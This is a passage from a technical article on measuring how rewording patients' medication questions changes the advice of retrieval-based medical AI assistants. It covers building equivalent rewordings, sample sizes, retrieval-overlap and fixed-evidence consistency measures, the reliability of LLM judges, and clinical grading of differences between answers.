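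A language model can instead judge whether two questions are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write rewordings and to judge them, so the judge could miss the same changes in meaning that the writer missed. They added an entailment check, and human annotators agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the roles, using GPT-4.1-mini to write and two newer models to judge. Sadanandan and Behzadan's rule is particularly useful. Their judge was told to keep a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. For a medication question, the equivalent rule would require both wordings to call for the same advice for every patient who might plausibly type them.

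Clinicians need to make the final decision, but they also disagree. When McCreery and colleagues had a second doctor label 836 pairs, the label matched the first doctor's intention in 87.6% of cases. One pair may show why. The original question is how many hours after taking an antibiotic someone can drink alcohol, and the supposed equivalent is about having a few drinks tonight after a last dose of azithromycin this morning. Doctors warn patients on metronidazole, another antibiotic, against alcohol, so the general question needs a caveat that the azithromycin question does not. Two clinicians should therefore check each rewording independently, without seeing the assistant's answers, and the tester should drop any they cannot agree on.

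### Six rewordings of one question

Take "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and the clinician's list of what the answer must contain. The table shows six invented candidates.

| Change | Candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Can I take ibuprofin with warfrin?" | Keep |
| Brand name | "Can I take Advil with warfarin?" | Keep |
| Lay term | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" | Keep |
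| Lay term | "Can I take a painkiller with warfarin?" | Reject |
| Negative framing | "Is it dangerous to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | Keep |
| Length | "I'm on warfarin and have had a headache since lunch. My doctor says ibuprofen is fine for me. Can I take it?" | Reject |

The "painkiller" and "blood thinner" versions both replace a drug with a broader everyday term, but only the "painkiller" version changes the right answer. The warning about ibuprofen applies to blood thinners generally but not to every painkiller, so the right answer to the rejected question starts with "yes, paracetamol". No general rule about synonyms separates the two cases, so a checker has to know the medicine.

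The last candidate adds a sentence that looks like background but triggers the exception for patients whose doctor has approved ibuprofen. Without that sentence, it would be a good test of length. Both rejected questions can go into the set of look-alikes, where the assistant's answer should change.

Mentioning a pregnancy, an age or a dose can have the same effect. If the patient adds that she is 30 weeks pregnant, the short answer is still "no", but a complete answer must also cover the risks of both drugs in pregnancy. A checker who compared only the short answers would wrongly accept that rewording.

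The negatively framed version stays in, although its correct answer begins with "yes" and the original's begins with "no", so the tester has to compare the advice rather than the first word. Whether a study includes reversed questions depends on what it scores. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared yes-or-no answers, so they set reversed questions aside, and their judge rejected 93.3% of the rewordings built on negation. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, compared the conclusions that answers drew from clinical trials, so they could pair "Is X safe for Y?" with "Is X dangerous for Y?".

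Their lay versions show that a simplification can easily become too broad, even after review by a physician and a health communication expert. "Adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". Carcinosarcoma is a rare and aggressive kind of womb cancer, and evidence on more common kinds may support different conclusions. The change did limited harm in their experiment because they gave the models the same trial reports for both wordings. In a test of retrieval, the broader wording would lead to searches for evidence on other cancers.

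### Realistic wording and open answers

A reworded question can have the same correct answer as the original and still be something no patient would type. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 675 questions from hospital notes, and two physicians reviewed each one. The physicians judged 97.8% of the questions consistent with the patient's record but only 73.3% realistically phrased. These were questions for clinicians to ask about a chart, so the figure does not apply directly to patients' questions. Imitating patients may be harder, since their messages contain misspellings, dialect and worry. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their questions, built from templates such as "How ineffective is X for Y?", lack most of these features.

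Faghih and colleagues argue that carefully filtered rewordings give a lower bound on the instability real users would encounter, because real questions vary more. This is plausible for differences in length and spelling, but it fails when a model invents odd phrases no patient would use, since these may change search results more than ordinary speech does. A tester can guard against this by having patients or clinicians write some of the rewordings and reporting those results separately.

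A program can score multiple-choice questions, but they can hide unreliability. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven versions of each medical exam question. Six were multiple-choice, with changes such as relabelling the options or moving the correct one, and the seventh had no options. GPT-5-mini scored between 81% and 91% on the multiple-choice versions, but it got all seven versions right for only 58% of questions. This drop is not a measure of sensitivity to wording, because some of the changes went beyond presentation. In one version, for example, the model had to pick the three wrong options.

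The researchers also found that some models scored above 50% on four-option questions when shown only the options, without the question. If a model can pick the answer without reading the question, rewording the question will seem to have little effect. Listing the options can also make the search vary less, because a system that includes them in its query searches for the same drug names every time. Patients don't supply options, so the test questions should be open-ended.

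### How many questions and how many rewordings

Suppose a tester writes five rewordings for each of 100 questions and compares the advice for each rewording with the advice for the original. The invented results are:

| Questions | Rewordings that changed the advice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

Of the 500 rewordings, 50 (10%) changed the advice. Rewordings of one question tend to give the same result, because they depend on the same few passages and the tester compares them all with the same original answer. Treating the 500 results as independent would give a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500) = 0.013 and a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 12.6%, which is probably too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends calculating the standard error from one average per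 question.

Here that means working with the 100 shares. Their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.242, so:

standard error = 0.242 / √100 = 0.0242

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0242 = 5.3% to 14.7%

The correct interval is nearly twice as wide. The ratio between the two variances is called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for it, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of rewordings per question and ρ runs from 0, when results for the same question are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. In the example, ρ is about 0.56 and the design effect is about 3.3, so the 500 results carry as much information as roughly 154 independent ones.

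The formula also shows where extra effort is worthwhile. If ρ and the 10% rate stay the same, the margins of error are:

| Questions | Rewordings of each | Total rewordings | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±4.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±4.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±3.4 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | ±3.7 |

Doubling the number of rewordings per question hardly reduces the margin of error. Testing 200 questions with two rewordings each gives a smaller margin than testing 100 with ten. For a margin of three points, the tester would need about (1.96 × 0.242 / 0.03)², or 250, questions. A pilot run can supply the standard deviation, here 0.242. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can estimate how many questions it takes to detect a given difference between two systems.

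The number of rewordings should depend on the types of change under study, with at least one per type for every question. Results for a single type are less certain than results for all types combined. With one misspelled version of each of 100 questions and a 10% rate of change, the margin of error is ±5.9 percentage points. If the score counts questions with at least one changed answer, the number of rewordings also has to be the same for every system compared. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the advice, 14% of questions would show a change with three rewordings and 40% with ten.

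About 50 questions is a sensible minimum, because *GYROval* reports that the usual formulas tend to understate the error when there are fewer independent units. The questions must also be independent of each other. Twenty questions about warfarin that all depend on one leaflet behave more like a single question, so the tester should group them as one unit.

Detecting rare but dangerous failures takes far more questions. Even if a vital warning appears in the answer to every rewording of 100 questions, rewording could still remove it for as many as 3% of questions, because a failure that affects 3% of questions has about a 5% chance of never appearing in a sample of 100.

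## Measuring the change and finding its source

Running a set of sound rewordings shows whether the advice changes. To find out why, the tester also needs to know which passages each wording retrieved and what the generator would have written if the passages had stayed the same. The final answers alone aren't enough because, as Muthyam points out, a poor answer can mean that the search missed the source, that the system found it but left it out of the generator's input, or that the generator had the right passage and failed to use it.

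### Three measurements

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* gives a formula for each part of the problem. Take a question q₀ and its rewordings p₁ to pₙ, and let R(p) be the set of passages that the search returns for wording p. Retrieval overlap compares the passages for two wordings:

overlap(pᵢ, pⱼ) = |R(pᵢ) ∩ R(pⱼ)| / |R(pᵢ) ∪ R(pⱼ)|

The numerator counts the passages that both searches returned, and the denominator counts all the distinct passages in either. If two searches return five passages each and share three, there are 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 distinct passages, and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Replacing one passage in five lowers the overlap from 1 to 4/6, or 0.67. In the warfarin example, the two wordings shared one of five distinct passages, the one on ibuprofen doses, so their overlap was 0.2. The score for a question is the average overlap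 across all pairs of rewordings, and five rewordings make ten pairs.

End-to-end consistency compares the answers when each rewording runs its own search:

yᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(pᵢ))

end-to-end consistency = average of sim(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs

Here sim is any measure of whether two answers match. The researchers mainly used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to output "yes" if two answers were consistent and "no" if they were not.

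Averaging over pairs gives lower figures than a reader might expect. If four of five answers include the bleeding warning, only six of the ten pairs agree, so consistency is 60%. Comparing each answer with the answer to the original question, as in the sample-size example above, would give a change rate of 20% for the same results. Figures from the two methods shouldn't appear side by side.

For fixed-evidence consistency, every rewording gets the passages that the search returned for the original question:

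yᵢ = LLM(pᵢ, R(q₀))

The tester then averages the similarities as before and subtracts end-to-end consistency. The difference is the propagation gap, the disagreement that disappears when the evidence is the same.

Suppose three of five warfarin answers warn the patient and two don't. Four of the ten pairs of answers agree, so end-to-end consistency is 40%. If all five answers include the warning when they are generated from the original question's passages, fixed-evidence consistency is 100%. The gap between the two scores is then 60 points, and the search caused the problem. If the same two answers still omit the warning, the gap is zero and the developer should look at the generator.

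The fixed-evidence run shows whether the search explains the disagreement, but its consistency score depends on which passages the tester fixes. If the search for the original question had missed the warning, all five answers might omit it, and consistency would again be 100%. It is therefore useful to add a run in which the generator receives passages that a clinician has judged sufficient, to see whether it can answer well at all. Perçin and colleagues did something similar when they supplied only correct documents. Typing errors made generators perform much worse without documents, but with the correct ones they mostly recovered, especially when only a tenth of the words contained errors.

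Studies use different terms, so comparing them requires checking the definitions. For example, *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) uses "retrieval consistency" to mean the coherence of the retrieved evidence, not whether the evidence stays the same when a question is reworded.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the search

The researchers applied the three measurements to six sets of general questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers from five Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each, which an embedding retriever selected. A larger Llama model wrote five rewordings of each question, and another judged the answers. The generator ran at temperature zero to limit variation between repeated runs.

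The table gives the results in per cent and the gap in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Question set | Retrieval overlap | End-to-end consistency | Fixed-evidence consistency | Propagation gap | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 10.7 | 48 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 10.9 | 32 |
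| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 21.5 | 42 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 11.4 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 | 15.0 | 32 |

An overlap of 27% to 52% means that two rewordings typically shared between two and three and a half of their five passages. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 22.2% of answer pairs disagreed when the system searched separately for each rewording, and 11.5% disagreed when both rewordings used the same passages, a reduction of 48%. Across the six question sets, using the same passages removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. A perfectly stable search would therefore have left this system with most of its inconsistency on five of the sets and about half of it on TriviaQA.

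Reading these shares as "the search's share" requires three assumptions. The generator must be about as sensitive to wording with the original question's passages as with the passages retrieved for each rewording. The judge must make mistakes at the same rate in both runs. The rewordings must keep the question's meaning, since any that change it make the generator look more erratic than it is. The share is also a net figure, because giving every wording the same passages may create some new disagreements while removing others, for instance when the original's passages suit one rewording badly.

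The gap also depends on the pairing of retriever and generator. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, the gap was 27.0 points with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B as generator, instead of 11.4, although the retriever, rewordings and retrieval overlap were the same. GPT-4o judged the Qwen answers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference that large suggests some generators depend much more than others on which passages they get. Across the five question sets tested with Qwen, keeping the evidence equal removed between 22% and 54% of the disagreement.

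### When the passages differ most

Across question sets, overlap does not predict the gap well. ELI5 had the lowest overlap and 2WikiMultiHopQA the highest, yet their gaps were almost the same. But question sets differ in many other ways that could affect the gap. In trivia, for example, several Wikipedia pages may contain the same answer, so losing one does little harm.

A comparison within one set is more informative. The researchers sorted the Natural Questions results by how much the passages overlapped:

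| Retrieval overlap | Share of questions | End-to-end consistency | Fixed-evidence consistency | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 0.2) | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% | 25.5 |
| Medium (0.2 to 0.5) | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% | 14.4 |
| High (0.5 to 1) | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 4.3 |

End-to-end consistency rose steadily with overlap, while fixed-evidence consistency hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the low-overlap questions were simply harder, making both the search and the generator erratic. If they were, the generator should also have been less consistent on them when it had fixed passages, but the difference was only about two points. That small difference is also evidence against the low-overlap rewordings having drifted in meaning, although identical passages could hide some drift by steering every answer the same way.

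The low-overlap questions make up 31% of Natural Questions but account for about half of the gap (0.31 × 25.5 = 7.9 of roughly 15 points). A developer could therefore start with the questions whose passages change most, and could find them from the search logs alone, without generating or judging any answers.

These figures have no error bars. The exact-match scores on the original short-answer questions are all whole percentages, as they would be if each set had 100 questions. If Natural Questions was that size too, the high-overlap group had only about 24 questions. The rise from 41.5% to 64.9% would probably also appear in a larger test, but with such a small group, the true size of the 4.3-point gap could easily be zero or ten points.

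A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. A generator that answers erratically whatever it reads will have a small gap, because giving it the same evidence for each wording doesn't help. When the researchers trained their generator to give matching answers to rewordings, both kinds of consistency improved in the high-overlap group, but the gap doubled to 8.6 points because fixed-evidence consistency improved more. The tester should report all three measurements and use the gap to help locate the source of the inconsistency.

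### Why average accuracy barely moved

Despite this disagreement, rewording hardly changed the system's average accuracy. On TriviaQA, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56.0% for the original questions to 55.0% for the rewordings. On Natural Questions, where an LLM judge scored the longer answers, it fell from 61.0% to 58.8%. The largest drop on any question set, by the same measures, was 2.7 points. However, Perçin and colleagues found large losses, as did Cao and colleagues in *Out of Style*.

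The main reason is probably the kind of rewording. When a strong model writes clean paraphrases, it replaces one good question with another, which may find better or worse passages, so gains and losses roughly cancel out. Consistent with this, giving every rewording the original question's passages raised accuracy on three of the six sets and lowered it on the other three, so the reworded searches found different passages but were about as good as the original ones. Typing errors, damaged names and irrelevant detail remove or bury information in the question and seldom improve a search, so their effects are mostly harmful and show up in the average.

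Accuracy can also fall when rewording leaves the question's meaning intact. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used only triage cases for which clinicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after a change of tone. On one of the three triage questions, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the case had an uncertain tone. On another, colourful language lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 78.5% to 67.1%. Tone may push a model towards particular recommendations, so that its errors don't cancel out. A neutral paraphrase is less likely to have this effect.

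Part of the contrast arises because Cao and colleagues reported relative losses, while the changes above are in percentage points.

Accuracy also misses every change from one wrong answer to another. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, only 11% of the answers to reworded questions contained the correct answer. At most 22% of pairs can therefore include a correct answer, but the judge found disagreement in 51.8%. If the judge was right, at least about 30% of pairs were two different wrong answers. Such changes can matter to a patient, since one wrong answer may be harmless and another dangerous.

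### A medical test with fixed evidence

The best medical evidence on how much the generator contributes to the variance comes from Yun and colleagues, who removed the search step. They took 368 systematic reviews from Cochrane, which combines the results of clinical trials, and used the abstracts of the trials behind each review, about five per review, as the evidence. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions with opposite framings, such as how effective and how ineffective meditation therapy is for anxiety disorders. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair from the same abstracts, in about 150 words with citations.

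An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer's conclusion about a particular outcome using one of four labels: higher with the treatment than with the comparison, lower, the same, or uncertain. Two answers agreed if they got the same label.

Yun and colleagues also had each model answer the positively framed question twice, which shows how much the conclusions vary when the wording stays the same. Conclusions agreed in 76.2% of these repeats and in 72.0% of the pairs with opposite framing. For each of the eight models, agreement was lower when the framing differed.

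Framing therefore added 4.2 points of disagreement to the 23.8 points found between repeats, so about 85% of the disagreement between oppositely framed pairs also occurs without any rewording. The effect of framing is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its margin of error is probably wider than published, because the regression treated the pairs as independent even though many concern the same review.

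The high rate of disagreement between repeats needs explaining, because other medical tests have found almost none. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), two small models gave the same answer at least 99% of the time over three repeats, with and without retrieval. That test used a temperature of 0.1 and made the models pick from listed options. Yun and colleagues left each model at its default temperature and had it write a paragraph, which a judge then interpreted. Their set-up is closer to a real assistant, but part of the 23.8% disagreement may come from the judge's inconsistency.

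Framing had a larger effect in longer conversations. Yun and colleagues also tested four-message conversations in which the patient asks about a treatment, mentions a friend's good or bad experience, draws a conclusion, and announces a decision to take or avoid the treatment. Agreement was 78.4% between repeats of these conversations and 70.7% between oppositely framed ones, a difference of 7.7 points compared with 3.0 for single questions. However, the later messages differ in meaning as well as wording, since "I'll proceed with X" and "I'll avoid X" describe different decisions and may deserve different replies.

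Oppositely framed pairs agreed 71.9% of the time in plain language and 71.5% in technical language, which is not a significant difference. But these figures measure how stable the conclusions were within each style, so they do not show whether a plain question led to the same conclusion as its technical version, which is what a patient who writes "womb cancer" would want to know. Yun and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold when the system does its own search, because plain and technical wording may then retrieve different documents. A generator given the same abstracts for both versions can answer from the technical terms in them, whichever words the patient used.

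### Unstable answers and changing documents

To look for the link between search and answers, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, first sorted questions by how stable the answers were, then checked whether the documents had changed. They tested 16 older language models on multiple-choice questions and called a question unstable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer less than 80% of the time. The answers to the other questions were either consistently right or consistently wrong.

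Their test on Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, did not use search. Each model's accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 1.4 points (one standard deviation) over 20 versions of the prompt, but between 31% and 70% of the questions received more than one answer. The versions differed only in the order of the answer options, so this is not an effect of rewording. Those percentages also include questions where only one of the 20 answers differed.

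Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval on two general datasets built from Wikipedia, Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER. They used BM25 to retrieve documents for ten machine-written paraphrases of each prompt and counted how often at least one paraphrase returned a different document.

| Answers with retrieval | Wiki-FACTOR: documents changed | FEVER: documents changed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 24% to 29% | 80% to 92% |
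| Consistently wrong | 42% to 46% | 85% to 91% |
| Unstable | 69% to 75% | 88% to 95% |

The ranges cover the different models. On Wiki-FACTOR the pattern is clear for every model, and the documents changed almost three times as often for unstable questions as for consistently right ones. On FEVER the documents changed for nearly all questions, including consistently right ones, so a changed document is evidently not enough to make an answer unstable. With changes that common, there was little room for a difference between the two groups, and for two models the documents changed slightly less often for unstable questions.

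The study did not hold the retrieved documents fixed while varying the wording, so it can't show how much of the instability the documents caused. Some of the instability may have come from vague prompts, which can separately make the search results and the generator's output less stable. In one example, the text to be completed is about an unnamed man who befriends the owner of a neighbouring tavern, and it has so little detail that the search returned widely varying documents, some of them unrelated. Ganesh and colleagues also did not check whether the paraphrases kept their meaning.

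Another example shows that answers can become less stable when a system partly improves. Without retrieval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually gave the wrong year for the retirement of a bar owner called Tarracino. With retrieval, some paraphrases found a document with the right year, and the model answered correctly. Other paraphrases missed that document, and the model repeated its old answer. The chance of two versions agreeing fell from 82% to 45%, although the system was right more often. Across the whole test, adding retrieval made many more answers consistently right, but it also turned some consistent errors into unstable answers. A developer who adds search to an assistant should expect some of this, and removing the search to restore consistency would bring back the original error.

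### Different passages with the same content

Retrieval overlap measures whether two searches return the same passages, so it can overstate the change in evidence when two leaflets carry the same warning. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a similar problem with patients' records, where a search that misses the exact source note may still find the same fact in another note. Hospital staff copy text from note to note and guidelines repeat one another, so overlap may overstate the change more in medicine than it does on Wikipedia.

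Overlap can also be high when a crucial passage is missing. Two searches that share four of their five passages have an overlap of 0.67, which falls in the high group in the Natural Questions table. If the passage missing from the second search is the only one with the bleeding warning, the patient still loses that warning. A medical tester should therefore record whether the retrieved passages support each item on the clinician's list of required content. For the warfarin question, that means checking every search for a passage that advises against ibuprofen, whichever document it comes from.

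New passages matter more when they conflict with the old ones. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested five models in healthcare and found that replacing the most similar documents with the most contradictory ones consistently lowered performance.

### Errors by the judge

Most of the consistency figures above depend on an LLM judge, because simpler comparisons don't work for long answers. On ELI5, end-to-end consistency was 8.6% when scored by shared words and phrases, and 62.8% when scored by the judge. Two good explanations of the same thing rarely use the same phrases. Text similarity can also miss a reversed conclusion. Yun and colleagues compared paired answers by their embeddings and by the medical terms, citations and numbers they shared. These measures differed negligibly between repeats and oppositely framed pairs, even though the conclusions of the oppositely framed pairs agreed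 less often.

The judges can also mark compatible answers as inconsistent. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, the prompt for long answers required the judge to reply "no" if two answers gave different information or addressed the question in different ways. Two compatible answers could fail that test if one added a useful detail. A consistency of 53% on Natural Questions therefore doesn't mean that 47% of the pairs contradicted each other. Some medical judges use finer labels. The five in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026) separate complementary answers from contradictory ones.

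Yun and colleagues did not systematically check their judge against human readers. They tested it on a related task, choosing among five possible conclusions for a trial abstract, and it was right 66.7% of the time. Identifying the conclusion of a single finished answer should be easier, as they argue, but even a fairly good judge's mistakes could account for much of the disagreement they found between repeats. If a judge labeled 90% of answers correctly and its mistakes were independent, two answers with the same conclusion would get matching labels only about 81% of the time. The actual effect is probably smaller, because a judge tends to make similar mistakes on similar answers.

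Subtracting one run from another removes only part of this error. Suppose the true end-to-end consistency is 60% and the true fixed-evidence consistency is 80%, so fixing the evidence removes half of the disagreement. A judge that mislabels 10% of consistent pairs and 10% of inconsistent pairs would report 58% and 74%. The measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 16, and the share of disagreement removed would fall from 50% to 38%. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate in both runs, the shares in the first results table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

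A second judge is a useful check if the tester compares verdicts on individual pairs. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1 Pro to score the same eight medical systems, and the two judges ranked them almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Two judges can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about many single answers, because the differences average out. A consistency test depends on those single verdicts, so clinicians should also label a sample of the pairs, including some that the judge passed as consistent.

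### The missing medical study

No published medical study appears to have recorded both the passages and the answers across rewordings and then repeated the test with fixed evidence. Perçin and colleagues came closest with their biomedical tests, but they measured recall and accuracy, not whether the passages overlapped or the answers agreed. Yun and colleagues measured agreement, but their tests did not involve search. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran 160 cardiology questions three times under each of four retrieval set-ups, which captures variation between repeat runs, but it did not reword the questions. The shares of a quarter to a half therefore come from general questions, an old model and Wikipedia, and the share for a medical assistant could fall well outside that range.

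A developer can run the missing test on their own assistant by adding the repeats that Yun and colleagues used to the measurements above. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Run | Answer pairs that agree |
|---|---|
| Same wording, same passages, repeated | 94% |
| Different wordings, same passages | 88% |
| Different wordings, each with its own search | 70% |

Of the 30 points of disagreement in the last run, 18 come from the search, 6 from the generator's response to wording, and 6 from repeat-run variation and the judge's errors. Without the repeat runs, the developer would have attributed all 12 points that don't come from the search to the generator's response to wording.

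This arithmetic assumes that the effects add up, which may not be true in medicine. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested health questions in three framings, with helpful and with harmful documents. Across the framings, the model Phi-4 scored between 91.7% and 93.8% with helpful documents, and between 57.9% and 72.8% with harmful ones. Wording mattered much more when the evidence was bad, so a fixed-evidence run with good passages could make a generator look less sensitive to wording than it is.

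For an individual failure, the developer can check for this by swapping the passages between two wordings. The results here are again invented:

| | With the passages for "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | With the passages for "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | Warns | Warns |
| "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner?" | Warns | Does not warn |

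The top right answer includes the warning even though no passage contains it, because the question names both drugs and the generator learned the interaction in training. Only the vaguer question combined with the poorer passages produces an answer without the warning. A fixed-evidence run would suggest that the search is at fault, since the warning returns when both wordings get the better passages. But if the developer kept the clearer question and changed only the passages, the search would seem to have no effect. Here either a better search or a clearer question would restore the warning.

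## Judging when a difference matters clinically

A consistency score counts a missing remark about taking tablets with food the same as a missing warning about bleeding. To decide whether an assistant is safe, the tester also has to grade each difference by the harm it could cause a patient.

Few studies of rewording have judged whether the differences in answers matter clinically. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues did so in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026). They asked language models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer care, each in two equivalent wordings. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave answers with the same meaning 97.3% of the time. A physician graded 35 pairs of answers that disagreed. In 16 pairs, one answer was correct and the other contained a clinically significant error. In the remaining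 19, the error was clinically insignificant.

The model read each patient's whole record, so search did not contribute to these errors. The answers were also easier to grade than open-ended advice, because each question, such as whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, had one right answer. A disagreement therefore usually meant that one answer was wrong.

### Five labels for a pair of answers

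The most detailed scheme for comparing medical advice comes from TransplantQA, a set of 1,115 patient questions about organ transplants, taken from forums, patient organisations and hospital websites. A language model, Qwen3-32B, answered each question from one patient handbook at a time, using 102 handbooks from 23 US transplant centres. If a handbook didn't cover the question, the model had to say so rather than answer from general knowledge. It answered the 311 general questions from every handbook and the other 804 only from handbooks for the matching organ, which produced 48,056 answers.

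The same model then compared each pair of answers to the same question and gave it one of five labels. The definitions and examples below come from *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (May 2026). The shares for each label come from a July paper by the same researchers, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026), and cover the 156,876 pairs in which both handbooks answered.

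| Label | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | At least one handbook does not cover the question | One handbook gives dietary advice and the other has no section on diet | Not counted |
| Consistent | Same recommendation | Both say to avoid grapefruit, which interacts with the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus | 22.9% |
| Complementary | Compatible, but with different detail or scope | One lists side effects and the other also explains how to manage them | 57.3% |
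| Divergent | Different enough to change what a patient does | One allows exercise 6 weeks after the transplant, the other after 8 to 12 weeks | 19.8% |
| Contradictory | Directly opposed | One centre accepts living donors with an incompatible blood group and the other does not | 0.06% |

About four in five of these pairs gave compatible advice. Only 87 pairs contained direct contradictions, compared with 31,057 divergent pairs, so a tester who looked only for contradictions would miss almost all of the disagreement.

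The May paper reports 5,730,465 comparisons, while the July paper reports 1,772,261. The May shares also differ, at 75.4% complementary, 12.9% divergent and 7.1% consistent. Only the July total fits the design, which allows at most about 1.86 million comparisons. The 102 handbooks form 5,151 pairs, so the 311 general questions produce 1,601,961 comparisons. No organ has more than 26 handbooks, which form 325 pairs, so the other 804 questions can add at most 261,300.

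The likely explanation is double counting. The program could resume after an interruption, and Li, Padman and Krishnan explain that they now count only completed results to avoid counting resumed work twice. Both papers seem to describe the same run, since they report the same number of answers and the same divergence rates for each organ. The May paper also describes a sample of 40 contradictory pairs as 46% of all contradictions, which implies a total of 87, the same as the July count. If the program repeated some questions more often than others, that would also explain the different shares.

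### Checking the labels against people

Two annotators labelled 200 pairs without seeing the judge's labels. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On the 146 pairs where the annotators chose the same label, the judge's kappa with them was 0.842. That figure overstates the judge's agreement with the annotators because it excludes the 54 harder pairs on which they disagreed. Over all 200 pairs, the judge's kappa was 0.706 with one annotator and 0.638 with the other, about the same as the annotators' 0.655 with each other.

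Of the judge's 18 errors on the 146 pairs, 14 were on pairs that both annotators had called complementary, and it labelled eight of those 14 divergent. The published scores imply that the annotators agreed with only slightly more than half of the judge's "divergent" labels in this subset. The judge's labels also depended on its instructions. When the researchers had the model choose a label first and supply the details in a second step, only 4 of 40 divergent pairs kept that label, and 31 became complementary. The 19.8% is therefore a rough estimate and may well be too high.

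The judge also rated the clinical significance of each disagreement as low, medium or high. On the 49 pairs available for comparison, its kappa was 0.385 with the first annotator and 0.827 with the second. The May paper reports only the lower figure. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.425, so severity seems hard for people to rate as well. The first annotator rated 15 pairs as medium, and the judge gave a different rating to all 15.

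However, the judge gave a high rating to every pair that either annotator rated high. The judge's ratings are too unreliable to estimate how much harm an assistant might cause, but they could help decide which pairs clinicians should read first. Forty-nine pairs are too few to show that a dangerous pair would never get a low rating.

### What is at stake when the source changes

TransplantQA varied the source and kept the wording fixed, so it cannot show how often a rewording changes the advice. It does measure how much the advice could change if a rewording led the search to a different handbook. In the May paper's example, a patient asks, three months after a heart transplant, when they can travel internationally again. The recommended wait could be three, six or twelve months, depending on the handbook.

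The stakes vary greatly by question. For a question about dental care, the 26 heart handbooks formed 325 pairs, and in 228 of these at least one handbook had no answer. Of the other 97 pairs, 17 were consistent, 28 were complementary and 52 were divergent, so more than half of the pairs that could be compared would have led patients to do different things.

A developer could combine such figures with the search logs. Suppose rewording changes the main source for 30% of questions, and 20% of the alternative sources diverge from the original. About 6% of rewordings would then change the advice for this reason (0.3 × 0.2). This estimate assumes that the original and alternative sources are no more alike than any other two, which is doubtful. In the July analysis, the share of consistent or complementary answers was 78.2% for handbooks from different centres on different organs, 83.7% for different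 centres on the same organ, and 89.8% for the same centre and organ. A hospital that searches only its own handbooks would therefore have fewer disagreements, but probably still some. The 89.8% figure is based on only 25 pairs of handbooks, which cover different phases of care, so some of their differences are probably appropriate.

Differences in advice between organs can be appropriate too. One kidney handbook schedules blood tests weekly for the first month and monthly after that, while one lung handbook schedules them every Monday and Thursday for twelve weeks. But if an assistant doesn't say which patients a schedule is for, a lung patient could follow the kidney schedule and have about six tests in those twelve weeks instead of 24.

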